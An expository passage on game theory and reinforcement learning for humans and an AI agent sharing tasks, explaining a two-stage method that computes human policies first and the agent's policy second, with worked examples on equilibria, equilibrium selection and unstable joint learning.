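# Computing human policies first and the AI agent's policy second in games they play together

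## Games with humans and an AI agent, and the two-stage procedure

When a person and a machine share an environment, the best choice for each usually depends on what the other does. A warehouse robot that waits beside a heavy crate helps if a human colleague comes to lift it, but gets in the way if the colleague has gone to carry small boxes. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, provides the concepts for stating this problem. Methods for solving it come from reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can find rewarding behaviour by calculation or by trial.

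The two-stage procedure first computes how the humans will act, under a fixed assumption about the AI agent, which many papers call the robot. It then computes how the AI agent should act among those humans. The obvious alternative is to compute everyone's behaviour together, but this has two known difficulties. The calculation can have several incompatible answers, and players who learn at the same time keep changing the problem that the others are trying to solve.

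### The lifting game

A human and an AI agent have to clear a storeroom. Each chooses between Joint (go to the heavy crate, which takes two to lift) and Solo (carry small boxes alone) without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff, a number that measures how well the work went.

| | AI agent: Joint | AI agent: Solo |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: Joint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Human: Solo** | 2 | 3 |

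Moving the crate together has the highest payoff. If the AI agent waits at the crate and the human doesn't come, the agent wastes only its own time, and the payoff is 2. If the human tries to move the crate alone, the human drops it, and the mess cancels the value of whatever the AI agent has carried.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Its usual symbol is π, with πₕ for the human's policy and πᵣ for the AI agent's (r for robot). A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against given policies of the other players. If U(πₕ, πᵣ) is the expected payoff, the human's best responses are

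BRₕ(πᵣ) = the policies πₕ that maximise U(πₕ, πᵣ).

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds a player's best response by fixing the other player's action and comparing the payoffs of the available responses. In the lifting game, if the AI agent chooses Joint, the human gets 4 from Joint and 2 from Solo, so the human should choose Joint. If the AI agent chooses Solo, the human gets 0 from Joint and 3 from Solo, so the human should choose Solo. The AI agent should also match the human's choice, because it gets 4 from Joint and 0 from Solo if the human chooses Joint, and 2 from Joint and 3 from Solo if the human chooses Solo.

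A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others:

πₕ ∈ BRₕ(πᵣ) and πᵣ ∈ BRᵣ(πₕ).

Both (Joint, Joint) and (Solo, Solo) pass this test, with the human's action written first. From (Joint, Joint), the payoff falls from 4 to 2 if only the human switches and to 0 if only the AI agent does. From (Solo, Solo), it falls from 3 to 0 if only the human switches and to 2 if only the AI agent does. In the two mismatched cells, either player gains by switching alone. The game therefore has exactly two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both do.

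Both players prefer 4 to 3, so a planner who controlled both would pick (Joint, Joint), but no planner controls the human. If the pair has settled on Solo, one player cannot reach the better outcome by switching alone, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the two equilibria to expect. The game is similar in structure to the stag hunt, the textbook game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

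### Situations that change from step to step

Most encounters between people and machines last longer than one choice. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, describes a situation that moves from state to state, depending on the current state and on everyone's actions. Its central ingredient is the transition probability

P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ),

the chance that state s′ follows when the human does aₕ and the AI agent does aᵣ in state s. Each player collects rewards along the way and tries to maximise their expected sum, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy now needs an entry for every state, π(a | s). The lifting game is a Markov game with one state and one step.

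Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. Every such game with finitely many players, states and actions, and γ below 1, has at least one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, according to the review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022). There may be more than one. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) puts humans and AI agents in the same Markov game. The humans follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, while the AI agents maximise expected utility. The paper examines whether their interaction settles into an equilibrium.

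The problem becomes much simpler once every policy but one is fixed. Suppose the AI agent follows a known policy πᵣ. From the human's side its actions are then just another source of chance, and one can average them out:

P(s′ | s, aₕ) = Σ πᵣ(aᵣ | s) · P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ), summed over the AI agent's actions aᵣ.

The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single decision-maker. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩, where the symbols stand for states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor. Such a process always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. According to Garrido-Merchán, the reduction is exact while the other players' policies stay fixed, but it fails when those players are learning too.

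If an AI agent chooses Joint with probability 0.8, the human's expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 from Joint and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 from Solo. The human has an ordinary maximisation problem, and the solution is Joint.

Backward induction extends this to many steps. It solves the last decisions first and then uses their values to solve the ones before:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum is over the next states s′.

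Suppose that, one step before the lifting game, the human can either walk to the storeroom or end the encounter by finishing a desk task worth 2.8 to both players. With γ = 0.9 and the AI agent just described, walking to the storeroom is worth 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, more than the desk task, so the human should go. The method works directly if the process never returns to an earlier state. If it can, applying the same equation repeatedly still converges to a single answer because γ is below 1.

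Once the AI agent's policy is no longer held fixed, the value carried backward from the storeroom is the lifting game's equilibrium value, which is either 4 or 3. After discounting, the walk is worth 3.6 or 2.7, so the human should go in the first case and stay at the desk in the second. The right decision at the desk therefore depends on which equilibrium the two play in the storeroom. Shapley's backward recursion avoids this problem because he applied it to two-player zero-sum games, where the equilibrium value is unique even when there are several equilibria. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that the recursion has no counterpart for general games.

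All of this assumes that players optimise, but people often do not. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In experiments, the average is about 30 and the winning number about 20, so a student who reasons all the way to 0 loses.

A common way to allow for imperfect choice is the Boltzmann policy, which takes better actions more often without always taking the best one:

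π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and β measures how strongly the person prefers better actions. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that the choice is uniformly random at β = 0 and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows. In the example above, Joint is worth exactly 1 more than Solo, so a human with β = 1 chooses Joint about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95%. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) traces the idea to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work and calls it the most common way of modelling random departures from optimal choice. The model handles systematic errors poorly. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the crate is too heavy for two people will always choose Solo, and no value of β describes that person well.

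### The procedure in outline

The two-stage procedure breaks the circle in which each player's best policy waits on the other's. It needs a world model, meaning the states, the available actions and the transition probabilities. It also needs a list of goals that the humans might have, some assumptions about how well they choose, and an objective for the AI agent. The distinctive ingredient is a fixed assumption about what the humans expect the AI agent to do. The calculation then runs in one direction:

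- **Stage one:** world model, possible goals g, assumption about the AI agent → human policies πₕ(a | s, g)
- **Stage two:** world model, human policies, the AI agent's objective → AI agent's policy πᵣ(a | s)

Stage one produces a goal-conditioned policy for each human, which describes how that person would act for each goal they might have. Together, these policies form the human model, which the AI agent uses to plan. Stage two treats the policies as part of the environment. After averaging the humans' behaviour over their possible goals, the AI agent faces a Markov decision process, provided that its reward depends only on states and actions and not on its policy as a whole. The procedure produces a policy for the AI agent and a prediction of what the humans around it will do.

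Stage one does not take the AI agent's final policy as an input, so no result from stage two can cause stage one to be rerun. In the lifting game, suppose stage one returns a human who always chooses Solo. Stage two then compares 2 with 3 and returns Solo. If stage one instead returns a human who always chooses Joint, stage two compares 4 with 0 and returns Joint. The procedure gives a single answer in each case, but that answer depends on the human model assumed at the start, and the procedure does not explain why the pair should end up at 3 or at 4.

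The two-stage procedure splits the problem between players, and can finish the humans' policies for all moments before it starts on the AI agent's. Each stage may still use backward induction. "Sequential decomposition" would be a fair description of this, but in control theory the phrase usually means a split over time. In *A Sequential Problem in Decentralized Detection with Communication* (2009), two observers need decision thresholds for every moment from 1 to T, and the decomposition replaces one search over whole sequences of thresholds with a series of searches, one for each moment. *Sequential decomposition of stochastic Stackelberg games* (2020) keeps that meaning even though one player leads and the other follows, because it works backward through time and solves for both players at every step. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric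 Information* (2026) still uses the term this way, alongside dynamic programming.

### Where the procedure comes from

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, stated the procedure for an AI agent among humans. The agent's objective is to increase the range of goals that people can attain, without knowing or guessing what any particular person wants. A goal is a set of states that someone might wish to bring about, and a person's power is, roughly, the logarithm of the effective number of goals that person can reach. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The human policies have to cover every possible goal, not just the likely ones, because measuring what a person could achieve requires knowing how that person would act in pursuit of each goal.

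The paper models humans as mixing habit with a Boltzmann policy and holding fixed beliefs about one another. These humans evaluate each of their own actions as if the AI agent would respond with the worst action it has not ruled out by a binding commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this pessimistic assumption to give the AI agent a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. The human model is therefore meant partly to predict human behavior and partly to shape the AI agent's incentives, so evidence that people are less pessimistic would count against it only as a prediction.

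They tried the method in a small gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, where a locked door stood between one simulated human and the cell the human wanted to reach. The AI agent was not told which cell that was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This proof of concept shows that the two stages can produce helpful behaviour when the agent does not know the human's goal, but it does not show how real people would respond.

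Later papers kept the AI agent's policy out of the human model but changed where the human policies come from. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes the goal-conditioned policy as given instead of deriving it from pessimism. It adds that people do not best respond to the AI agent's policy, which they cannot observe, but they can adapt to the agent's past behaviour because the current state carries traces of it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise treats the human policy as the AI agent's model of a person, not as a claim that the person acts optimally.

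In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham claim that computing the human policies first avoids "issues around non-uniqueness of strategic equilibria and non-stationarity in learning". The argument for uniqueness is that no human policy depends on the AI agent's final policy or on the other humans' computed policies, so the players have no mutual best responses to reconcile. Learning in stage two is meant to be stationary because the human policies have stopped changing by then. However, they guarantee a unique solution only for games that never return to an earlier state. They are also less sure that learning will converge in stage two than in stage one, because the AI agent's reward in stage two depends on what humans can achieve under the policy it is still learning.

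## Recognising the problem: several equilibria and moving learning targets

Computing the human policies first is worthwhile only where computing or learning all the policies together would go wrong. This can happen because the game has several equilibria or because each player's learning target moves as the others learn, and either problem can occur without the other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, but players who keep switching to their best responses never settle on it. The lifting game has several equilibria, but when someone who knows all the payoffs solves it on paper, there are no moving targets because nobody is learning.

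### Counting the equilibria

The first check in a small game is whether each player's best action depends on what the other does. If one player has an action that is strictly best regardless, the other player can respond to it. For example, if carrying boxes separately were worth 1 instead of 3, the AI agent would prefer Joint whatever the human did (4 against 0, or 2 against 1). The human would then come to the crate, and there would be one equilibrium. In the actual lifting game, both players want to match each other, so there are two pure equilibria and a mixed one.

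In the mixed equilibrium, each player randomises in the proportion that leaves the other indifferent between its actions. Let p be the probability that the human chooses Joint and q the probability that the AI agent does.

- The human expects 4q from Joint and 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from Solo. These are equal at q = 0.6.
- The AI agent expects 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from Joint and 3(1 − p) from Solo. These are equal at p = 0.2.

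The expected payoff is 2.4, worse than either pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is also unstable. If the AI agent chose Joint slightly more often than 60% of the time, the human would do better with Joint, which would give the AI agent even more reason to choose it. The two probabilities are more useful as thresholds. The human should go to the crate only if the AI agent is at least 60% likely to be there, while the AI agent needs just a 20% chance that the human will come. The thresholds differ because, compared with both carrying boxes, the payoff is 1 lower if the AI agent waits at the crate alone and 3 lower if the human tries to lift it alone.

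People who choose imperfectly can have fewer equilibria than perfect optimisers. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses better actions more often and correctly anticipates that the others do the same. In its most common form, the logit version, each player follows a Boltzmann policy. For the lifting game this gives two equations:

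p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5q − 3)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5p − 1)))

The terms 5q − 3 and 5p − 1 are the advantage of Joint over Solo for the human and the AI agent, respectively. At β = 0 both choose at random. At β = 1 there is only one solution, in which the human chooses Joint with probability about 0.86 and the AI agent with probability about 0.96. At β = 2 there are three solutions. One is close to Joint, one is close to Solo, and the third is between them. In the solution close to Solo, the human chooses Joint less than 1% of the time and the AI agent about 13%. Multiple equilibria therefore arise only when the players respond sharply to each other. Here any β below 0.8 rules them out, because a change in one player's probability then changes the other's by a smaller amount, and successive adjustments shrink towards zero.

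Listing every equilibrium is impractical in a game with thousands of states, but one can solve the game repeatedly from different starting points. Different answers prove that the game has more than one equilibrium, though others may exist even if every run gives the same answer.

### Rules for choosing one

Game theorists have tried to remove the ambiguity with a rule that picks one equilibrium in every game. Robert Aumann argued in his foreword to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book that theory needs such a rule, because an equilibrium makes sense only if each player knows what the others will do.

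Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that is better for everyone. In the lifting game that is Joint, with 4 against 3.

Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance compares equilibria by the product of what each player loses by deviating alone. At Joint, the human loses 4 − 2 = 2 and the AI agent loses 4 − 0 = 4, so the product is 8. At Solo, the human loses 3 and the AI agent loses 1, so the product is 3. Joint has the larger product, so it is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

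McKelvey and Palfrey's rule starts from random choice at β = 0 and follows the solution of the two equations as β grows. This path, the principal branch, leads to a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In the lifting game it leads to (Joint, Joint), although the human leans slightly towards Solo at first. Against an AI agent that chooses at random, Solo is worth 2.5 to the human and Joint only 2. The AI agent leans towards Joint, which is worth 3 to it, while Solo is worth 1.5. Once its probability of Joint passes 0.6, at β ≈ 0.27, Joint becomes better for the human too.

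All three rules must agree when two players share one payoff and have two actions each, so their agreement here is less reassuring than it looks. The risk-dominance products are (4 − 2)(4 − 0) for Joint and (3 − 2)(3 − 0) for Solo. Both subtract the same two mismatched payoffs, so the equilibrium with the higher payoff has the larger factors and therefore the larger product. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves that the principal branch also leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two players have equal stakes, which shared payoffs guarantee.

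The rules can lead to different equilibria when the equilibria have different payoffs. *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas*, part of the documentation for the game-solving software sGameSolver, uses a stag hunt in which each player gets 10 if both hunt stag and 5 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8.

| Rule | Lifting game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Joint (4 against 3) | Stag (10 against 5) |
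| Risk dominance | Joint (8 against 3) | Hare (16 against 4) |
| Principal branch | Joint | Hare |

At β = 1, each player on the principal branch hunts stag only about 2% of the time.

The principal branch also depends on details that shouldn't matter. Suppose both players in the storeroom can carry either red or blue boxes, and the colour doesn't affect the payoff. Each player now has three actions, so the branch starts with Joint at one third instead of one half. The human leans more strongly towards boxes, and at β ≈ 0.52 the human's probability of Joint drops to 0.2. Beyond that point boxes are better for the AI agent as well, and the branch ends at Solo, so splitting one action into two identical ones has changed the selected equilibrium. For symmetric games, Zhang proves the stronger result that adding one suitable action that no sensible player would take can make the branch select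 any strict symmetric equilibrium (one where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff). He doesn't regard this as fatal, because Russell Cooper and colleagues found in experiments in 1990 that such actions can affect which equilibrium people reach.

The units of the payoffs also affect which equilibrium the quantal response calculation selects. Multiplying the AI agent's payoffs by 0.01 changes none of its best responses, and Joint remains risk-dominant. But in the calculation the agent now chooses almost at random until β is very large. The human settles on Solo long before then, and the agent eventually follows. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows more generally that the branch need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium when the players' stakes differ.

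Even where the rules agree, people may not follow them. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on a two-action coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose its action. An AI agent that went to the crate because all the rules select Joint would be relying on the human to follow the rules too, which the rules can't guarantee.

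### Carrying a rule over to Markov games

In a Markov game, a selection rule has to choose the players' behaviour in every state at once. Homotopy methods do this by solving an easy version of the game, then changing it in small steps into the original game and correcting the solution after each step. The principal branch is a path of such solutions as β changes. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, extended it to finite discounted Markov games. They proved that a branch leads from random choice to one Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state.

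The other main approach is Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. It starts from a prior, an initial guess about how everyone behaves. At first each player best responds to the prior alone, so the game splits into separate Markov decision processes, one per player. The procedure then gradually shifts weight from the prior to the policies the players are actually using. In the lifting game, with a prior that each player chooses Joint with probability 0.5, the human starts with Solo and the AI agent with Joint. When the actual policies have a weight of 0.2, the human expects Joint from the AI agent with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and switches to Joint. Both choose Joint from then on. The first step closely resembles stage one of the two-stage procedure, where humans respond to an assumed AI agent, but tracing goes on to make all the policies consistent with one another.

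Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) added logarithmic penalties that keep every action's probability above zero along the way. Their version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every finite discounted Markov game, while the earlier one had a guarantee only for generic games, meaning all but exceptional cases. It can also be used to look for several equilibria, because different priors may lead to different ones. They report that it solves games "of considerable size in reasonable times". *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria* (Dang, Herings and Li, 2022) also uses a logarithmic barrier to obtain a smooth path.

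The calculation is still much larger than solving for one player. With 1,000 states, two players and five actions each, there are 10,000 action probabilities and 2,000 state values, and all of them must be consistent with one another at every step of the path. Once the human's policy is fixed, the AI agent's problem has 1,000 state values, and ordinary dynamic programming can solve it. Games written as trees of successive moves are harder still if one treats every complete plan as a separate strategy, because the number of plans grows exponentially. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) avoids listing the plans by working with sequences of moves.

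All these methods also need the human's payoffs as an input, so an AI agent that doesn't know what the people around it want must guess their payoffs before it can follow the path. Even if it reaches the end, it has found only one equilibrium, and the humans may be heading for a different one.

### Learners that change each other's problem

The second difficulty arises because learners estimate the value of their actions from experience instead of calculating it. In joint training, a second learning program usually stands in for the human. Suppose two learners practise the lifting game, each keeping a running estimate of the value of Joint and Solo. Both begin by choosing at random. After long practice, each takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and explores the other 10%. They then discard their old data and start estimating again.

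| Period | Joint probability: human, AI agent | Human's values: Joint, Solo | AI agent's values: Joint, Solo | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.6, 2.1 | 2.2, 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 2.9 | 3.8, 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.6, 2.1 | 2.2, 2.7 | 2.25 |

After period 1, the human switches to Solo and the AI agent to Joint. Both learners' estimates were accurate when made, but each learner's switch has made the other's estimates wrong. After period 2, both switch again and land in the worst cell of the table. From there they repeat periods 2 and 3 forever, with an average payoff of 1.45, although their payoffs are identical and either pure equilibrium would give them at least 3.

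This is called non-stationarity: each learner's environment includes the other's policy, so its transition probabilities and rewards change whenever that policy does. Having several states makes the problem worse, because an outdated value in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. In the desk task example, a human who once found the storeroom unrewarding may stay at the desk. If the AI agent later starts choosing Joint 80% of the time, the storeroom becomes the better choice, but a human who has stopped going there will never find out.

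The outcome depends on how the learners adjust. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player counts the other's past actions and best responds to their overall frequencies. Suppose both players in the lifting game start as if they had seen one Joint and one Solo. In the first round, the human chooses Solo and the AI agent chooses Joint, as before. The human has now counted Joint in two of three actions, above the threshold of 0.6, and the AI agent has counted it in one of three, above 0.2. Both choose Joint in the second round and every round after it. The cycle ends because counting all past actions makes each player slower to change.

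As Ozdaglar and colleagues point out, players in fictitious play wrongly assume that their opponent's policy is fixed. Even so, their beliefs converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game and in every game where all players share one payoff. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game where the beliefs never converge. These results apply when players repeat the same game, and much less is known about games where the players' actions change the state.

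Policy gradient methods directly adjust a policy's probabilities in small steps, in the direction that raises the learner's expected reward. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, note that earlier work had established convergence for particular classes of Markov game, including two-player zero-sum games and common-interest potential games, where one function tracks every player's gain from changing policy. For general Markov games, they prove that policies that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with high probability. If the equilibrium is deterministic (no player randomises) and any deviation would lower the deviating player's expected reward, a modified version of the method reaches it in a finite number of steps. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for policies that start far from any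 such equilibrium. They also discuss V-learning, an algorithm that works in all finite Markov games, but there only the long-run record of play converges, and only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

Even when learning converges, the first difficulty remains. Both pure equilibria of the lifting game are strict, and Hofbauer observes that a strict equilibrium attracts every adaptive process that starts near it. With exact gradients, equal learning speeds and small steps, we can calculate where each start leads. The shared payoff is U = 5pq − 3p − q + 3, so the human's probability p moves in proportion to 5q − 3 and the AI agent's probability q moves in proportion to 5p − 1. Training leads to Joint if p + q starts above 0.8 and to Solo if it starts below 0.8. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, 32% of training runs end at Solo. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection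 via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, use the same idea to define two further selection rules for a related process. One selects the equilibrium that learners reach from the centre, and the other selects the equilibrium that attracts the most starting points.

When joint training fails to settle, freezing all but one learner and continuing to train can show whether moving targets are the cause. If that learner's values then become steady, the other learners' changes were destabilising it. If its values still fluctuate, something else is the cause, perhaps noisy rewards or too large a step size.

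### Conventions that strangers don't share

Joint training can also run smoothly and reach the highest possible score, yet produce an AI agent that is useless to anyone but its training partner. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Say-Select. Alice sees five balls, each worth +1 or −1, and calls out a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who is blindfolded and hears only that number, then picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up is put back with a value of −1.

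The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball whose number Alice calls, and to quit when she repeats a number. But "1" could just as well mean the third ball and "2" the fifth. There are 120 ways to match five numbers with five balls, and each earns the same score if both players use it, so the reward doesn't favour the natural code. Early in training, the learners match a number with a ball by accident and earn a reward. They repeat that match, and further successes reinforce it until a whole code has formed. A second run with a different random seed will probably produce a different code. If a person uses one code and the AI agent uses another drawn at random, they will on average agree about only one ball in five.

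A high score with the original partner can't reveal hidden conventions, but researchers can test for them by training several pairs separately and then exchanging their members. If agents do well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's, the game has several conventions and each pair has learned one by chance.

Hu and Sadigh keep joint training but add information about which convention people prefer. A person writes an instruction, such as one telling Bob to select the same number as Alice. A language model estimates how well each action fits the instruction, and the learning algorithm favours actions that fit. The language model need not play well itself. One with about 6 billion parameters failed to determine when Bob should quit, but the agents learned this through reinforcement learning. In the card game Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents with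 different styles, and people coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction. The method relies on both sides using the same convention, so it depends on the person following the instruction too.

### Steadying joint learning

Several other remedies keep all the players learning but control how their policies change. One is to have players learn at two speeds. In the dynamics that Ozdaglar and colleagues review for zero-sum Markov games, players quickly learn how to act in each state but slowly revise their estimates of what future states are worth. Because those estimates change slowly, the game hardly changes while the players are learning how to act in it. This leads to an equilibrium even if players can't observe their opponent's actions and don't know that the game is zero-sum. But the guarantee is for zero-sum games, and most interest in AI agents that work with people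 concerns games with shared or partly shared goals.

Giving the players different learning speeds can also help, since the faster one then sees an almost constant partner. In the lifting game, however, the choice of speeds affects the outcome. Two gradient learners that start at p = q = 0.5 reach Joint if they learn equally fast. If the human learns more than nine times as fast as the AI agent, they reach Solo, because the human gives up on the crate before the AI agent is there often enough.

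Updating one player at a time has a similar effect. It ends the cycle in the table above, because with a shared payoff no best response can make either player worse off. But the outcome depends on who updates first. If both start by choosing at random and the human updates first, the human moves to Solo and the AI agent follows. If the AI agent updates first, it moves to Joint and the human follows. Researchers who alternate updates therefore still have to justify the order and starting point. This also applies to nested training, in which one side learns fully after each change in the other.

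The most elaborate of these remedies changes the direction of the updates. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, present a method that they first named HALyPO and later HALO. They trained simulated humanoid robots in pairs, with one standing in for the human, to push and carry large objects together. At each step HALO computes two directions for the combined policies. The first, u_ind, collects the changes that each learner would make if its partner stayed the same. The second, u_team, is the direction that most increases the team's reward. The "rationality gap" is half the squared distance between them:

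V = ½ ‖u_ind − u_team‖²

HALO then takes the update d that is closest to u_ind among those that shrink the gap fast enough, meaning that ∇V · d ≤ −σV for a chosen rate σ > 0. If the learners' own update already satisfies this condition, HALO uses it unchanged. Otherwise it removes just enough of the part that would keep the gap open. The approach comes from control theory, where engineers show that a system is stable by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues prove that V never rises if the steps are small enough, and that it tends to zero under standard conditions on the step size.

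The experiments compared HALO with two methods that update one agent at a time, HAPPO and HATRPO, and with PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the learners' updates. They covered nine scenarios, such as turning a corner with a long board.

| Method | Success rate | Rationality gap V | Conflicting updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 77.1% | 4.89 | 72.5% |
| HATRPO | 80.8% | 1.53 | 54.2% |
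| PCGrad | 82.1% | 0.20 | 25.0% |
| HALO | 86.0% | 0.09 | 4.2% |

The ranking is the same in every column, which supports the idea that conflicting updates hurt coordination. The benefit is smaller than the change in V. HALO cut the gap by 98% compared with HAPPO, while failures fell from 22.9% to 14.0%. Its performance levelled off after about as much training as HATRPO's and slightly more than PCGrad's. When the pair had to pivot with a long board, the projection alone raised success from 74.9% to 79.5%, and two further adjustments raised it to 82.3%.

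A small gap also does not affect which equilibrium the learners reach. In the lifting game with exact gradients, each player's preferred change is already one component of the team's direction. V is therefore zero everywhere, HALO makes no correction, and the same 32% of random starts end at Solo. HALO removes conflict between the learners' updates, but learners can reach the worse equilibrium without any such conflict.

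Zhang and colleagues also tested their robot with a real person, and compared it with one trained without a learning partner. In that robot's training, the human was modelled as a moving load with preset motion and some random noise. In narrow passages, it dropped the object in 60% of trials, while the robots trained with HALO and PCGrad never did. With the long board, it dropped the object every time, and the other two each did so in 20% of trials. There were only five trials per task, so 20% means one drop. The result is some evidence against computing an AI agent's policy from a crude human model. It is weaker evidence against fixing the human model in general, because the preset human had no goals and didn't respond to the robot, and the robot trained with it also received less information about its partner's movements.

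## First stage: computing the human policies

Heitzig and Potham (2025) compute the human policies with three equations for each human and each possible goal. The result can change completely depending on what they assume the human expects from the AI agent.

### The three equations

The human receives a reward U of 1 on reaching any of the states in a goal g and 0 otherwise. No state in a goal may be reachable from another, so the human can collect the reward only once. The value of a situation is then the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. For a human with goal g in state s, the equations are

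(1) Q(s, g, aₕ) = E_others [ min over aᵣ of E_s′ [ U(s′, g) + γₕ V(s′, g) ] ]

(2) πₕ(s, g) = ν π⁰(s, g) + (1 − ν) · Boltzmann policy for Q(s, g, ·) with parameter β

(3) V(s, g) = Σ πₕ(aₕ | s, g) Q(s, g, aₕ), summed over the human's actions aₕ.

Equation (1) is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner bracket is the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over the possible next states. The minimum then picks the action that is worst for this human among those the AI agent has not ruled out by a commitment. Finally, E_others averages over what the other humans might do, according to fixed beliefs μ. These beliefs can come from social norms. For example, on a road where people keep right, each human expects the others to keep right and so does the same.

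Equation (1) takes the minimum separately for each goal, so the hostile AI agent it imagines acts as if it knew what the human wanted, although the real one doesn't. The minimum is also inside the average over the other humans' actions, so the imagined agent can react to those actions. Suppose a room has two exits and a colleague is equally likely to be standing in either. An AI agent that had to choose an exit in advance could trap the human only half the time. The agent in equation (1) blocks whichever exit the colleague has left free, so it traps the human every time.

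In equation (2), the human follows a habit π⁰ with probability ν and otherwise chooses by a Boltzmann policy based on the values from equation (1). Both ν and β can vary from state to state, for example if people are more careless when they are hurried. Equation (3) averages the values over this mixed policy, so the humans value a future situation by what they will probably do there, including mistakes and habits.

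None of the three equations contains another human's computed policy, so a program can solve separately for each human and each of that human's possible goals. Three humans with 25 possible goals each give 75 independent problems. If the humans instead knew one another's goals and best responded to one another, there would be 25³ = 15,625 combinations of goals, each with its own game and perhaps several equilibria. The drawback of solving separately is that the humans' beliefs about one another may be wrong. For example, each may expect the others to stay clear of a doorway when, under the computed policies, they all go through it.

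### Why the minimum leaves no game to solve

In the lifting game, the AI agent's worst response to Joint is Solo, which gives the human 0, and its worst response to Solo is Joint, which gives the human 2. The equations work with these payoffs in the same way as with probabilities of reaching a goal. A fully rational human chooses Solo. A Boltzmann human with β = 1 chooses Joint with probability 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

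In equation (1) the AI agent responds after seeing the human's action, so the human gains nothing by randomising. Each action has one worst-case value, and the human only has to compare these values. Randomising would help if the human imagined an opponent who had to choose at the same moment. A human who chose Joint 20% of the time would then expect 2.4 whatever the opponent did, more than the 2 that Solo guarantees. But finding this mixture would mean solving a small zero-sum game in every state.

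Suppose the human also acts out of habit 30% of the time, and the habit is always to go to the crate. The probability of Joint rises from 0.12 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 0.38. The AI agent needs only a 20% chance that the human will join it to make going to the crate worthwhile, so the habit alone could change what the agent does.

### Working backward and learning by trial

If the game never returns to an earlier state, backward induction solves the equations. The following steps apply it to the example where the human first chooses between a desk task and the storeroom, with β = 1 and no habits.

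1. In the storeroom, Joint is worth 0 and Solo is worth 2. The human chooses them with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, so being there is worth 0.88 × 2 ≈ 1.76.
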